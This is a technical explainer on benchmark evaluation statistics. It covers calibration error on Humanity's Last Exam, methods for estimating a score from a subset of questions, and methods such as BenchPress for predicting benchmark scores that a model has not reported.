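Expected calibration error has a slightly lower floor. With bins of 100, the floor is 4 points instead of 5, because the average size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard deviation. The effect of noise also shrinks faster as true gaps grow, because noise that doesn't change the sign of a gap averages out. If the true gap is 5 points in every bin, expected calibration error is about 5.8 points and RMS calibration error is about 7.1.

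Sorting answers into bins of 100 adds unnecessary noise to the calibration error of models that repeat the same confidence. If 1,000 answers all have a confidence of 95%, equal-width bins keep them together, but bins of 100 split them arbitrarily into ten groups. Each group's accuracy then varies by chance, although there is only one confidence level to check.

### Gaps that cancel in wide bins

Making bins wider reduces the noise but can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin contains 50 answers at 40% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 20 are right. Confidence is off by 20 points in both groups, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its gap is zero.

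*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) shows that, leaving noise aside, binning can only reduce the apparent calibration error, because positive and negative errors in the same bin cancel. The proof concerns models that predict a whole probability distribution rather than state a confidence, but the cancellation works in the same way. In Kipnis's example, the miscalibration swings from positive to negative and back 50 times across the range, and the true error is 0.127 on his scale. With exactly 50 bins, each would cover one full cycle, and the apparent error would be zero. With 303 bins, it would be about 0.12.

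Kipnis also derives the largest number of bins that still lets a test detect an error of a given size. For 5,000 samples and his target error rate, the limit is 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the number of samples, so doubling the test set allows four times as many bins. It also grows with the fourth power of the error, so halving the error to be detected divides the limit by sixteen.

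Cancellation within bins is probably a minor problem on the full exam. If a model's confidences are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each of the 25 bins spans only 4 points. If those confidences are random and the model is right half the time, its true RMS calibration error is 28.9 points, and using 25 bins would measure it as 28.8. With only 200 questions, bins of 100 would span 50 points each and lower the measured error to 25 points, and a single bin would lower it to zero.

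### The leaderboard in November 2026

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed 55 entries in late November 2026. The top entry had an accuracy of 54.80 ± 1.94% and a calibration error of 39. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.50 ± 2.00% and a calibration error of 20. The list gives a 95% interval for every accuracy but none for calibration error.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration error. Scale Labs ranks a model by counting how many others have an interval entirely above its own, which leaves the entries from second to sixth tied, with accuracies from 44.32% to 46.50%. Four of the five have a listed calibration error, and the values are 20, 51, 51 and 38. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies one of the entries at 51 as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the one at 38 as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

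The number of questions gives a rough margin of error in place of the missing intervals. A fresh set of questions would change both the confidences a model states and which of its answers are right. For a calibration error well above the noise floor, each of these sources adds a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), which is 1 point for 2,500 independent questions. The combined standard error is at most 1.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of just under 3 points. The difference between 39 and 20 is therefore far too large to be chance, but the difference between 39 and 38 could easily be.

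Not every entry used the same questions. On 2,500 questions, each right answer is worth 0.04 percentage points, so every accuracy must be a multiple of 0.04. Two of the 55 accuracies are not multiples of 0.04. They are the runner-up's 46.50% and the 24.37% of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their intervals are also wider than 2,500 questions would give. By the binomial standard error formula, the runner-up's interval implies about 2,390 questions and Kimi K2.5's about 2,160. A few other intervals also differ from what 2,500 questions would give, but by no more than 0.03 points.

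About 14% of the exam's questions require an image, and Kimi K2.5 probably answered only the other 2,150. If so, its accuracy and its calibration error of 67 could be higher or lower than they would be on the full exam.

The runner-up's missing questions cannot explain its better calibration. If it had answered the other 110 or so with full confidence and got every one wrong, its calibration error would rise from 20 to at most about 29, still well below the top entry's 39. Its accuracy on all 2,500 questions would be between 44.5% and 48.9%, depending on how many of the missing questions it got right, which is still lower than the top entry's.

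It is less certain that the runner-up would also have the lower expected calibration error. Its RMS figure of 20 allows an expected calibration error between 4 and 20, and the top entry's 39 allows 15 to 39. These ranges overlap, but the order could reverse only if the top entry's gaps were concentrated in a small share of its answers and its calibration were nearly perfect on the rest. That seems unlikely, though a model that often omitted its confidence could come close to this pattern.

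### Random and constant confidence

A calibration error needs a baseline. In April 2025, Han and colleagues compared four OpenAI models with versions of the same models whose confidences they had replaced with random numbers between 0 and 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
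| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

The three older or smaller models did much worse than random. Han and colleagues concluded that o3 was not significantly better than random, even though its calibration error was far below o1's. They saw no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy, and its confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range. It improved on o1 mostly by stating lower confidences on an exam where most answers were wrong.

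The baseline depends on accuracy. When confidence is random, accuracy is the same at every confidence level, so the gap at confidence c is c minus the overall accuracy. The average squared gap is the variance of the confidences plus the square of their average distance from the accuracy. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the mean is 0.5, which gives:

random calibration error = √(1/12 + (0.5 − accuracy)²)

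For o3 this comes to 41 points, not 36, and the formula gives a value 4 to 6 points above the published baseline for all four models. Some of the models' own figures also look low. RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 83 points for o3-mini and 85 for o1, but the published figures are 80 and 83. Either the averages come from different sets of answers or the calculation understates calibration error by a few points. The comparison between o3 and its random version should still be fair if both were calculated the same way.

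The formula is lowest at an accuracy of 50%, where it gives 29 points. Both leading entries of November 2026 are close to that accuracy, so random confidence would give either one an error of about 29 points. The top entry's error of 39 is worse than that, and the runner-up's 20 is better. Of the 14 entries with an accuracy above 25% and a listed calibration error, only the runner-up has a lower error than the formula gives for its accuracy.

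A constant confidence level is a much harder baseline to beat. If o3 had stated 20% on every question, its true calibration error would have been close to zero, and its measured score would have been about 4 because of the noise floor. But those confidences would not have helped a user tell which answers to trust. A low calibration error shows that confidence matches accuracy on average at each level, but a useful model must also give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

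The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome of each answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It needs no bins, and it equals the squared RMS calibration error plus the average of a(1 − a), where a is the true accuracy at each confidence level. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.25. If it instead stated 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones, both would be zero.

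Replacing the squared differences in the Brier score with absolute differences would be a bad mistake because it would reward overconfidence. Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median outcome, while expected squared error is lowest when it is the mean. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an expected absolute difference of 0.30, while stating 70% gives 0.42. With squared differences, stating 70% gives the better score, 0.21 against 0.30. Expected calibration error avoids this problem because it averages the outcomes within a bin before taking the absolute value.

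### Bias corrections and confidence intervals

The simplest correction for the noise floor subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap. For a bin of m answers with observed accuracy a, the estimate is a(1 − a)/(m − 1). If a bin of 100 answers has an average confidence of 60% and 50 are right, its squared gap is 0.01 and the noise estimate is 0.0025. The corrected value is 0.0075, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 points instead of 10. The corrected calibration error is the square root of the average of these values over the bins.

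This would barely change the leading entries, lowering the top one from 39 to 38.7 and the runner-up from 20 to 19.4 at most. For a perfectly calibrated model, the corrected average is negative about half the time. Analysts usually report zero in that case, which brings back a little upward bias.

Another method uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This reduces noise if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. But when confidence has little relation to accuracy, as with o3 on this exam, the method could stop at very few bins, and large gaps between confidence and accuracy could cancel within a bin.

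*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends avoiding bins. Its method sorts the answers by confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence. One summary is the total's largest distance from zero, divided by the number of answers. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time, this would be about 1.3 points on 2,500 questions, compared with the 5-point floor for bins of 100.

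The running total is closer to expected calibration error than to RMS calibration error. In the earlier example, a gap of 20 points on all answers and a gap of 100 points on a fifth of them would both give a drift of 20. Gaps that alternate rapidly can still cancel, because each one reverses the drift from the one before.

Confidence intervals for calibration error need more care than those for accuracy, because the ordinary bootstrap adds resampling noise to the noise already in the data, which raises the measured error. If a perfectly calibrated model scored 5, its bootstrap samples would average about 7. No sample can have a calibration error below zero, so the interval would almost certainly exclude the true value of zero. At a score of 39, the bootstrap raises the average by only about 0.3 points and should work reasonably well.

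A better interval starts from the corrected estimate. When the true calibration error is well above zero, this estimate is approximately normal, and the usual plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works. Near zero, the normal approximation is poor for the square root, so it's safer to calculate an interval for the squared error and take the square root of its upper end. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time, the corrected squared error has a standard error of about 0.0007 with 25 bins of 100 questions. The upper end of a typical interval would be about 0.0014, which corresponds to a calibration error of 3.7 percentage points. The exam therefore cannot reliably distinguish perfect calibration from an error of 3 or 4 points.

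### Questions selected because models failed them

Besides sampling error, the way questions were selected is a reason to be careful with these figures. A question could enter the exam only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, done no better than chance. Scale Labs received over 70,000 submissions, of which 13,000 passed this filter and went to human review.

Filtering out questions that models answered correctly makes them look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions gets 800 right. On an exam that keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 80 percentage points. Newer models were not used in the filtering, so the effect on them is weaker, but it persists to the extent that they make the same mistakes as older ones. o3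 was overconfident on this exam and underconfident on GSM8k, so neither result describes its calibration in general.

Wrong official answers have a similar effect, because a model that answers correctly with high confidence then counts as confidently wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports ambiguous questions and incorrect answers in the exam and provides a revised version. According to Wikipedia, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, a finding the exam's team partially replicated. Those two subjects make up 18% of the exam, so this would affect roughly 5% of all questions. Even if a model answered every affected question correctly, fixing the official answers would reduce the average gap by only about 5 points. That is a small part of a calibration error of 39, but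 it could be much of a calibration error below 10.

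## Estimating a benchmark score from a fraction of its questions

Running a whole benchmark can take a lot of computing time. Evaluating one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM, a large collection of tests, took 4,200 GPU hours (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*). Many researchers therefore run only k of a benchmark's N questions and estimate the score on all N. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on the subject and found no fraction of questions that is safe to remove from every benchmark.

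In this section, an error is the estimated score minus the model's actual score on all N questions. Predicting a model's score on a benchmark when it has answered none of the questions is a separate problem.

### The error of a random subset

The simplest estimate is the model's score on k questions drawn at random. Suppose the model gets a share p of all N questions right. If the draws were independent, the estimate would have variance σ²/k, where σ² = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass/fail score.

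The draws are not quite independent, because no question comes up twice. The deviations of all N results from p add up to zero, so if one question deviates by d, the others deviate by −d/(N − 1) on average. The covariance between any two draws is therefore −σ²/(N − 1), and the sum of k results has variance kσ² − k(k − 1)σ²/(N − 1). Dividing by k² and taking the square root gives:

RMSE = √(p(1 − p)/k) × √((N − k)/(N − 1))

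The second factor, the finite-population factor, falls to zero when the subset is the whole benchmark. With N = 1,000, k = 50 and p = 0.5, the first factor is 7.07 points and the second is 0.975, so the RMSE is 6.9 points. The errors are close to normal, so the MAE is about 5.5 points. The same method's reported error is therefore about a fifth lower in a paper that uses MAE instead of RMSE.

For small subsets, the error depends much more on the number of questions than on the fraction of the benchmark they represent. Fifty questions from a benchmark of 12,000 give an RMSE of 7.1 points, only slightly higher than fifty from a benchmark of 1,000.

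For a given benchmark, the formula makes the error proportional to √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of questions run. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average MAE of 1.05 points across 44 text benchmarks when scores are estimated from a random half of the questions. Scaling this figure with the formula predicts 4.58 points for 5% of the questions and 7.35 for 2%, close to the measured 4.60 and 7.37. Without the finite-population factor, the prediction for 2% would be 5.25.

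To estimate the wider skill, not just the score on these 1,000 questions, a reader would leave out the finite-population factor and use 7.1 points instead of 6.9.

### Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks

More elaborate methods use the results of earlier models, often called source models. Anchor Points (Vivek et al., 2024) groups questions that the same source models tend to get right. It runs the new model on one question from each group and weights the result by the group's size. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates the new model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses them to predict the results on the remaining questions.

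On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, random sampling needed more than 400 questions to match the accuracy of the tinyBenchmarks method with 100. Since the error of random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, it must have been about twice that of tinyBenchmarks at 100 questions. But the comparison used a random split of models into source and test groups, so the two groups were alike.

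These methods also need enough source models to get the weights right, because asking more questions reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct wrong weights. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten source models. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the MAE of random sampling fell from 8.7 points with 10 questions to 3.7 with 50, while the MAE of Anchor Points rose from 13.3 to 14.4.

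The RMSE and MAE of an estimated benchmark score don't measure how well a method predicts individual questions. In their results with 20 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, the tinyBenchmarks method and their own had nearly equal MAEs, 6.8 and 6.9 points, but the tinyBenchmarks method was about 9 percentage points worse at predicting which questions a model would get right. Its mistakes on individual questions partly cancelled in the total.

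### Selecting questions for a regression

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats the task as an ordinary statistical problem. Its method, mRMR, first picks the question whose results are most informative about the source models' full scores. It then keeps adding the question with the highest ratio of relevance to overlap, where overlap is how much its results repeat those of the questions already chosen.

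A ridge regression then predicts the full score from the results on the subset. It gives each question a weight, fitted to the source models, and penalizes large weights because there are often more questions than source models. A version marked "++" also has weights for pairs of questions, so getting both right can raise the predicted score by more than the sum of their individual weights.

For pass/fail questions, the study used 448 models on seven benchmarks and about 80 models on six others. It fitted each method to 15, 30 or 50 source models, tested it on the remaining models, and repeated this with five random splits. With 30 source models, mRMR++ had the lowest errors on both 5% and 10% subsets. With 15, the tinyBenchmarks method was the better choice for low errors.

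The table gives errors in percentage points for 10% subsets of the seven benchmarks, with 30 source models. The last three columns show a harder test, in which the source models came from the weakest half and the test models were the strongest 30%.

| Method | RMSE | MAE | Ratio | RMSE, stronger models | MAE, stronger models | Ratio, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.93 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 11.36 | 10.54 | 1.08 |
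| mRMR+ | 2.22 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 12.17 | 11.35 | 1.07 |
| Search++ | 2.31 | 1.86 | 1.24 | 11.18 | 10.38 | 1.08 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.35 | 1.85 | 1.27 | 4.28 | 3.67 | 1.17 |
| Search+ | 2.48 | 1.93 | 1.28 | 11.32 | 10.46 | 1.08 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 1.24 |
| Random | 3.54 | 2.80 | 1.26 | 3.82 | 3.12 | 1.22 |
| Anchor Points | 4.88 | 3.77 | 1.29 | 11.69 | 9.04 | 1.29 |

Search+ and Search++ try 10,000 random subsets and keep the one whose regression predicts held-out source models best.

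In the ordinary test, RMSE and MAE rank the methods in the same order except for one pair. Search++ has a lower RMSE than tinyBenchmarks but a slightly higher MAE, and both differences are well within the margins of error. The ratios of RMSE to MAE range from 1.24 to 1.29, close to the 1.25 expected for normally distributed errors. They show no sign of the heavy tails found in the chemistry data, although each figure is an average over seven benchmarks, so an unusual benchmark could go unnoticed.

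### Models stronger than the source models

Developers most want to estimate a score from a fraction of the questions for a new model that may be better than any before it. The regressions did very badly in this setting. The RMSE of mRMR++ rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points, while the RMSE of random sampling rose only from 3.5 to 3.8.

Random sampling beat every method except AIPW on RMSE, MAE and two measures of ranking. The same was true in an easier version that drew source models from the weakest 70%. With the weakest half as source models, mRMR++ put 24% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for random sampling.

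The ratios help explain the failure. A ratio of 1.08 means that nearly all the errors were about the same size, as they would be if the method mispredicted every strong model's score by roughly 10 points in the same direction. Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR++ tends to predict too low a score for the best models, a common effect of regression towards the average. The method also favors questions of medium difficulty, and a strong model may pass nearly all of them.

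Anchor Points is the only method whose standing clearly depends on the metric. On the stronger models, it ranks seventh of eight by RMSE but fourth by MAE. Its MAE is lower than those of the four regressions by more than the margins of error, but its RMSE is too close to three of theirs to tell apart. Its errors are smaller on average but vary more in size, and more of them are large.

A model's strength seems to affect the error much more than whether it comes from a new family. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, the RMSE of mRMR++ stayed at 1.9 points.

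Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had reached a similar conclusion after testing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. They ran 50 questions per model and reported MAE. When the source and test models were similar, a regression on a random subset of questions had an MAE 37% lower than that of the plain average of the same questions. When the test models were stronger than the source models, no existing method consistently beat the plain average.

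Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) corrects the plain average for an unusually easy or hard subset of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model gets 60% right on a subset of 50. A regression on the source models' results predicts 58% for those 50 questions and 54% for the other 950, so the subset was probably easy. The corrected estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (54 − 58) = 56.2%. An error that shifts all the regression's predictions equally cancels out, because the correction uses only the difference between them.

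### Why one random subset can mislead about every model

The 6.9 points derived above apply to one model over many random subsets. Developers often draw one subset and use it for every model. If that subset happens to be easy, most of the models' scores will be too high.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues worked out the consequences. Let ρ be the average correlation between two models' errors over repeated subsets, and M the number of models. If all the models have the same σ, the average error across models has a standard deviation of:

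σ × √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Testing more models shrinks only the term with M. The part that depends on ρ remains, and ρ is usually positive because language models share designs and training data and tend to fail the same questions. The MAE across models can't be smaller than the absolute value of their mean error, so an unusually easy or hard subset always gives a high MAE.

Suppose ρ is 0.3, each subset has 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and many models each get half of the 1,000 right. The MAE averaged over all subsets is still 5.5 points. Half of the subsets give an MAE between 4.6 and 5.0, but one in twenty gives about 8 or more. This long tail appears even though each model's errors are still close to normal.

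An average over 80 models is therefore less certain than it looks. If the models' errors were independent, the MAE would vary by about 0.5 points from subset to subset. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, it varies by about 1.2 points, as much as it would with only 11 independent models. Switching to RMSE hardly helps, because both measures vary by roughly a fifth of their value.

Bowyer and colleagues' results fit this account. Their 95% interval for the RMSE of random sampling is 3.54 ± 0.22 points. Treating the errors of all the test models as independent would give a margin of only about 0.04, which is roughly the margin they report for AIPW, a method that corrects for the difficulty of the subset.

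Ling, Zhong and colleagues propose BestRand to avoid bad draws. The method first draws a random pool of questions four times the size of the final subset and runs five "probe" models on it. It then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Other models answer only the questions in that subset.

On the text benchmarks, BestRand with 5% of the questions had an MAE of 3.9 points, compared with 4.6 for random sampling. Random sampling would need about 6.8% of the questions to match it. The gain is modest and requires running the probes, so BestRand is worthwhile only when many models use the same subset. BestRand also had a lower error on stronger models, with an MAE of 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random sampling and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks.

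Comparisons with the other methods need some caution because Ling, Zhong and colleagues used 10,000 random draws for random sampling and BestRand but only three for each of the others. In the main experiments, the other methods also had only five source models to learn from. With hundreds or thousands of source models, the strongest of these methods did about as well as BestRand.

### Subsets that spread questions evenly

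A subset can also be too easy or too hard by design. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) convert each question's text into a list of numbers and link questions whose numbers are close. They then look for the largest set of questions with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set. This removes questions on similar topics without using any model's results.

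They tested 66 models on four benchmarks. The average MAE was 3.5 points when they linked only the closest questions and 11.2 when they linked so many that few questions remained. Four algorithms for choosing the subset gave nearly the same errors, so the choice of algorithm mattered far less than the size of the subset.

It would be wrong to conclude that the way of choosing questions doesn't matter. At exactly the same size, random subsets had much lower MAEs than the recommended version of the method:

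| Benchmark | Questions in subset | MAE, independent set | MAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The random results agree with the finite-population formula, which gives an MAE of at most about 3.2 points for 116 of GPQA's 446 questions. The independent sets had larger errors because spreading the questions evenly over topics changed the mix of difficulty, which moved many models' scores in the same direction. They still ranked the models about as well as random subsets did, with rank correlations with the full benchmark between 0.975 and 0.996.

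When two models answer the same questions, any error they share cancels and doesn't affect their ranking, but small subsets still rank similar models poorly. Suppose one model is 3.5 points better than another and their results differ on a quarter of the questions. By the paired formula for pass/fail tests, the difference has a standard error of about 16 points on 10 questions and 3.2 points on 250. On the normal approximation, the better model would score higher a little under 60% of the time with 10 questions and about 87% of the time with 250.

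*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that no method for choosing very small subsets could consistently rank models that scored 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Ranking fairly similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size random sampling was competitive with the other methods.

### Metric, subset size or stronger models

The choice between RMSE and MAE matters least here. It changes the reported error by about a fifth when the errors are roughly normal. The usual conversion, which multiplies MAE by 1.25 to get RMSE, fails when a method overestimates every model's score or underestimates every model's score. For example, it would give mRMR++ an RMSE of 13.2 points on stronger models, but the actual figure is 11.4.

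Subset size has a larger effect. With random sampling, cutting the subset from 10% of the questions to 5% multiplies the error by 1.45, and cutting it from 10% to 2% multiplies the error by 2.3.

For methods that learn from earlier models, the shift to stronger models matters most. It multiplied the RMSE of mRMR++ by almost six. When the new models were similar to the source models, random sampling would have needed about 27% of the questions to match mRMR++ with 10%, but on stronger models it would have needed only 1.2%. The regression is therefore a good choice for tracking versions of a model during training, if their scores stay within the range of the source models. For a new model that may be the best so far, a random subset or AIPW is much safer, and the main decision is then how many questions to run.

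## Predicting benchmark scores a model has not reported

Developers publish scores on different sets of benchmarks, so a table of models and benchmarks has many gaps. BenchPress, a method from Microsoft Research, predicts a model's missing score from its scores on other benchmarks. Unlike methods that run a subset of the missing benchmark's questions, it runs none of them. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the table, and used BenchPress to predict the rest.

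In this section, an error is the predicted score minus the published one. Published scores are noisy, so even an ideal predictor would have some error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more than 5 when different software runs the test.

### The logit transform and matrix completion

BenchPress first applies the logit transform to each percentage score s:

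logit(s) = log(s / (100 − s))

The logit transform converts a score of 50% to 0 and a score of 90% to 2.2. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. Adding 0.405 on the logit scale raises a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 90% only to 93.1%.

BenchPress then standardizes each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 now means one standard deviation better than the average model on that benchmark. The prediction for a missing score is:

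model's average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark has two matching numbers, v₁ and v₂, one for each underlying factor. These numbers adjust the predicted score for models that are unusually good at some kinds of task and weak at others.

The fitting method, alternating least squares, starts with random values. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and finds the models' numbers that minimize the squared errors on known scores plus a small penalty for large values. Then it holds the models' numbers fixed, does the same for the benchmarks, and repeats the two steps. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

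Suppose a model's average is 0.8, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and the benchmark's are 0.6 and 0.5. The prediction is 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.9. If the benchmark has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, this becomes 0.4 + (1 × 0.9) = 1.3, or a score of 79%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because a related method predicted hidden scores best with two. They also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores. This is weaker evidence because those parts were small. The part with the most benchmarks covered 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two factors can explain a lot of the variation among so few models.

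### Errors on hidden scores

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from all the remaining scores. They repeated this with different random splits, which gave about 20,000 test predictions for each method they compared. Two further tests used only a few known scores from each model being predicted. In one, these scores came from the same five benchmarks for every model, chosen to minimize error. The other predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only older models as training data and a few randomly chosen scores from each new model.

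| Test | Median absolute error | Known scores counted as zero errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each model's scores hidden | 4.63 | No |
| Same test, predicting the benchmark's average | 10.04 | No |
| Five chosen benchmarks known | 3.93 | Yes |
| Five cheaper benchmarks known | 4.55 | Yes |
| New models, one score known | 9.20 | Yes |
| New models, five scores known | 4.83 | Yes |
| New models, ten scores known | 2.57 | Yes |

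BenchPress learns something useful, since its typical error is less than half that of predicting the benchmark's average. The figures in the last five rows need more care because the calculation counts each score revealed in the test as a prediction with zero error.

This matters most for models with few published scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21, and when ten are revealed, those ten count as zero errors. The median of the 21 errors is the eleventh smallest, so the reported median of 0.5 points is the smallest error on the 11 scores that were predicted. With ten scores revealed, the reported medians range from 0.5 to 1.8 points for the seven new models with 21 to 25 scores, and from 4.2 to 5.7 points for the three new models with 65 or more.

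For a typical new model, which has 34 scores, the reported median is about the 43rd percentile of the real errors when five scores are revealed and about the 31st when ten are. Part of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from counting more revealed scores as zero errors. An MAE would have the same problem, but a reader could correct it by dividing by the share of scores that were actually predicted. Correcting the median requires the individual errors.

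The 3.93 figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, since at most 16% of its errors are automatic zeros. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they later predicted, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate for other data.

### Why the headline figures are medians

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because the errors are heavy-tailed and "a few large misses would dominate the mean". They give no MAE or RMSE for BenchPress.

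Suppose a method makes nineteen errors of 4 points and one of 50. The median is 4, the MAE is 6.3 and the RMSE is 11.8. The large miss accounts for 40% of the total absolute error and 89% of the total squared error. If it grew to 90 points, the median would still be 4, while the MAE would rise to 8.3 and the RMSE to 20.5. The median would stay at 4 even if nine of the twenty errors were 50 points.

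The median absolute error is a reasonable way to describe the error of a typical prediction. It is also fairly precise whether or not the errors have heavy tails. Its standard error is 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of errors and f is the probability density of the absolute errors at the median. With 100 normal errors, the standard error is 11.7% of the median, compared with 7.6% for MAE, so the median needs about 2.4 times as many items to be as precise. With t-distributed errors at 2 degrees of freedom, the median's standard error rises only to 13.3%, while MAE and RMSE no longer have finite standard errors.

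A plain average is also a poor choice here because some of the benchmarks are not scored in percentages. Codeforces, a programming contest site, gives a rating, and Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix* lists Vending-Bench 2 in dollars. A pooled MAE would count an error of 300 rating points as 300 percentage points. Replacing the 50 in the example with 300 gives an MAE of 18.8 and an RMSE of 67, neither of which means much. The median is hardly affected, but it is better to put the errors in comparable units first.

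Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, divides each benchmark's errors by that benchmark's standard deviation, then adds up the squared errors and reports the share of variance that the predictions explain. This lets large errors count without letting benchmarks scored on rating scales dominate the total. In Smola's tests, a method like BenchPress's was not significantly better than a linear prediction from the correlations between benchmarks.

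Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report the median absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the published score. For BenchPress it is 7.8%. This measure inflates small errors on low scores. A prediction that is 2 points too high has a percentage error of 2.5% if the true score is 80%, but 100% if the true score is 2%. The problem is extreme for OmniDocBench, a document-reading test with scores near zero. Predictions of its scores from one other benchmark had a median error of 2.4 points and a median percentage error of 132%.

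Squared errors can also look misleadingly small. *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) predicts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and describes its MSE as near zero. Its best methods score between 0.002 and 0.005 on a summary of MSE over subsets of different sizes. If we read this summary as an average MSE, the corresponding RMSEs are about 4.5 and 7 points on a 100-point scale. Predictions this accurate are useful for some purposes, but few people would describe a 7-point error as near zero.

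### 20,000 predictions from 2,604 scores

The 20,000 test predictions cover only 2,604 published scores, so each score is predicted nearly eight times on average, with different sets of other scores hidden. If a developer published an unusually high score, BenchPress will probably underestimate it every time, so the repeated predictions add less information than predictions of new scores would.

The formula for grouped test items gives a rough estimate of the effect. If repeated errors on the same score have a correlation of 0.8, the 20,000 predictions are equivalent to about 3,150 independent ones. Even the 2,604 scores are not independent, because a model that is hard to predict on one benchmark is often hard to predict on others. Each model has 31 scores on average, so a correlation of 0.1 between the errors on the same model's scores would reduce the 2,604 scores to the equivalent of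 about 650 independent ones.

If the errors were normally distributed, a median of 4.63 points would have a standard error of 0.04 points with 20,000 independent predictions and 0.2 with 650. The fifteen best versions of the methods had medians between 4.62 and 4.67, so their order means little. Changing the minimum number of scores a model or benchmark needed to be included moved BenchPress's median between 3.83 and 4.92. Its median was 4.43 on an updated table of 4,905 scores from August 2026.

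A better way to measure the uncertainty is to resample whole models, keeping all of a model's errors together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this in a separate check of the number of factors, using the 17 newest models. The sample size for those intervals is therefore 17, however many scores each model has.

### Holding out one lab at a time

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, holds out larger groups. Amin predicts scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The data cover 34 models from ten labs, and the prediction is a straight line:

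GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

To test how well the method works for a new lab, Amin removes all of one lab's models, fits the line to the others and predicts the removed models' scores. Only four labs had the three models needed for this test. The MAEs were 6.5 points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic.

Amin reports the average as 9.2 ± 2.4, but the 2.4 is the standard deviation between the four labs, not the standard error of their average. If the four are treated as a random sample of labs, a 95% interval for the average would run from about 5 to 14 points.

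The errors of the line fitted to all 34 models show why whole labs should be held out. Seven of Anthropic's eight models scored lower on GPQA than the line predicts. These errors also show how much one model can matter. The largest, 26.2 points, belongs to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Errors of the fitted line | Median absolute error | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 models | 5.75 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Without Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

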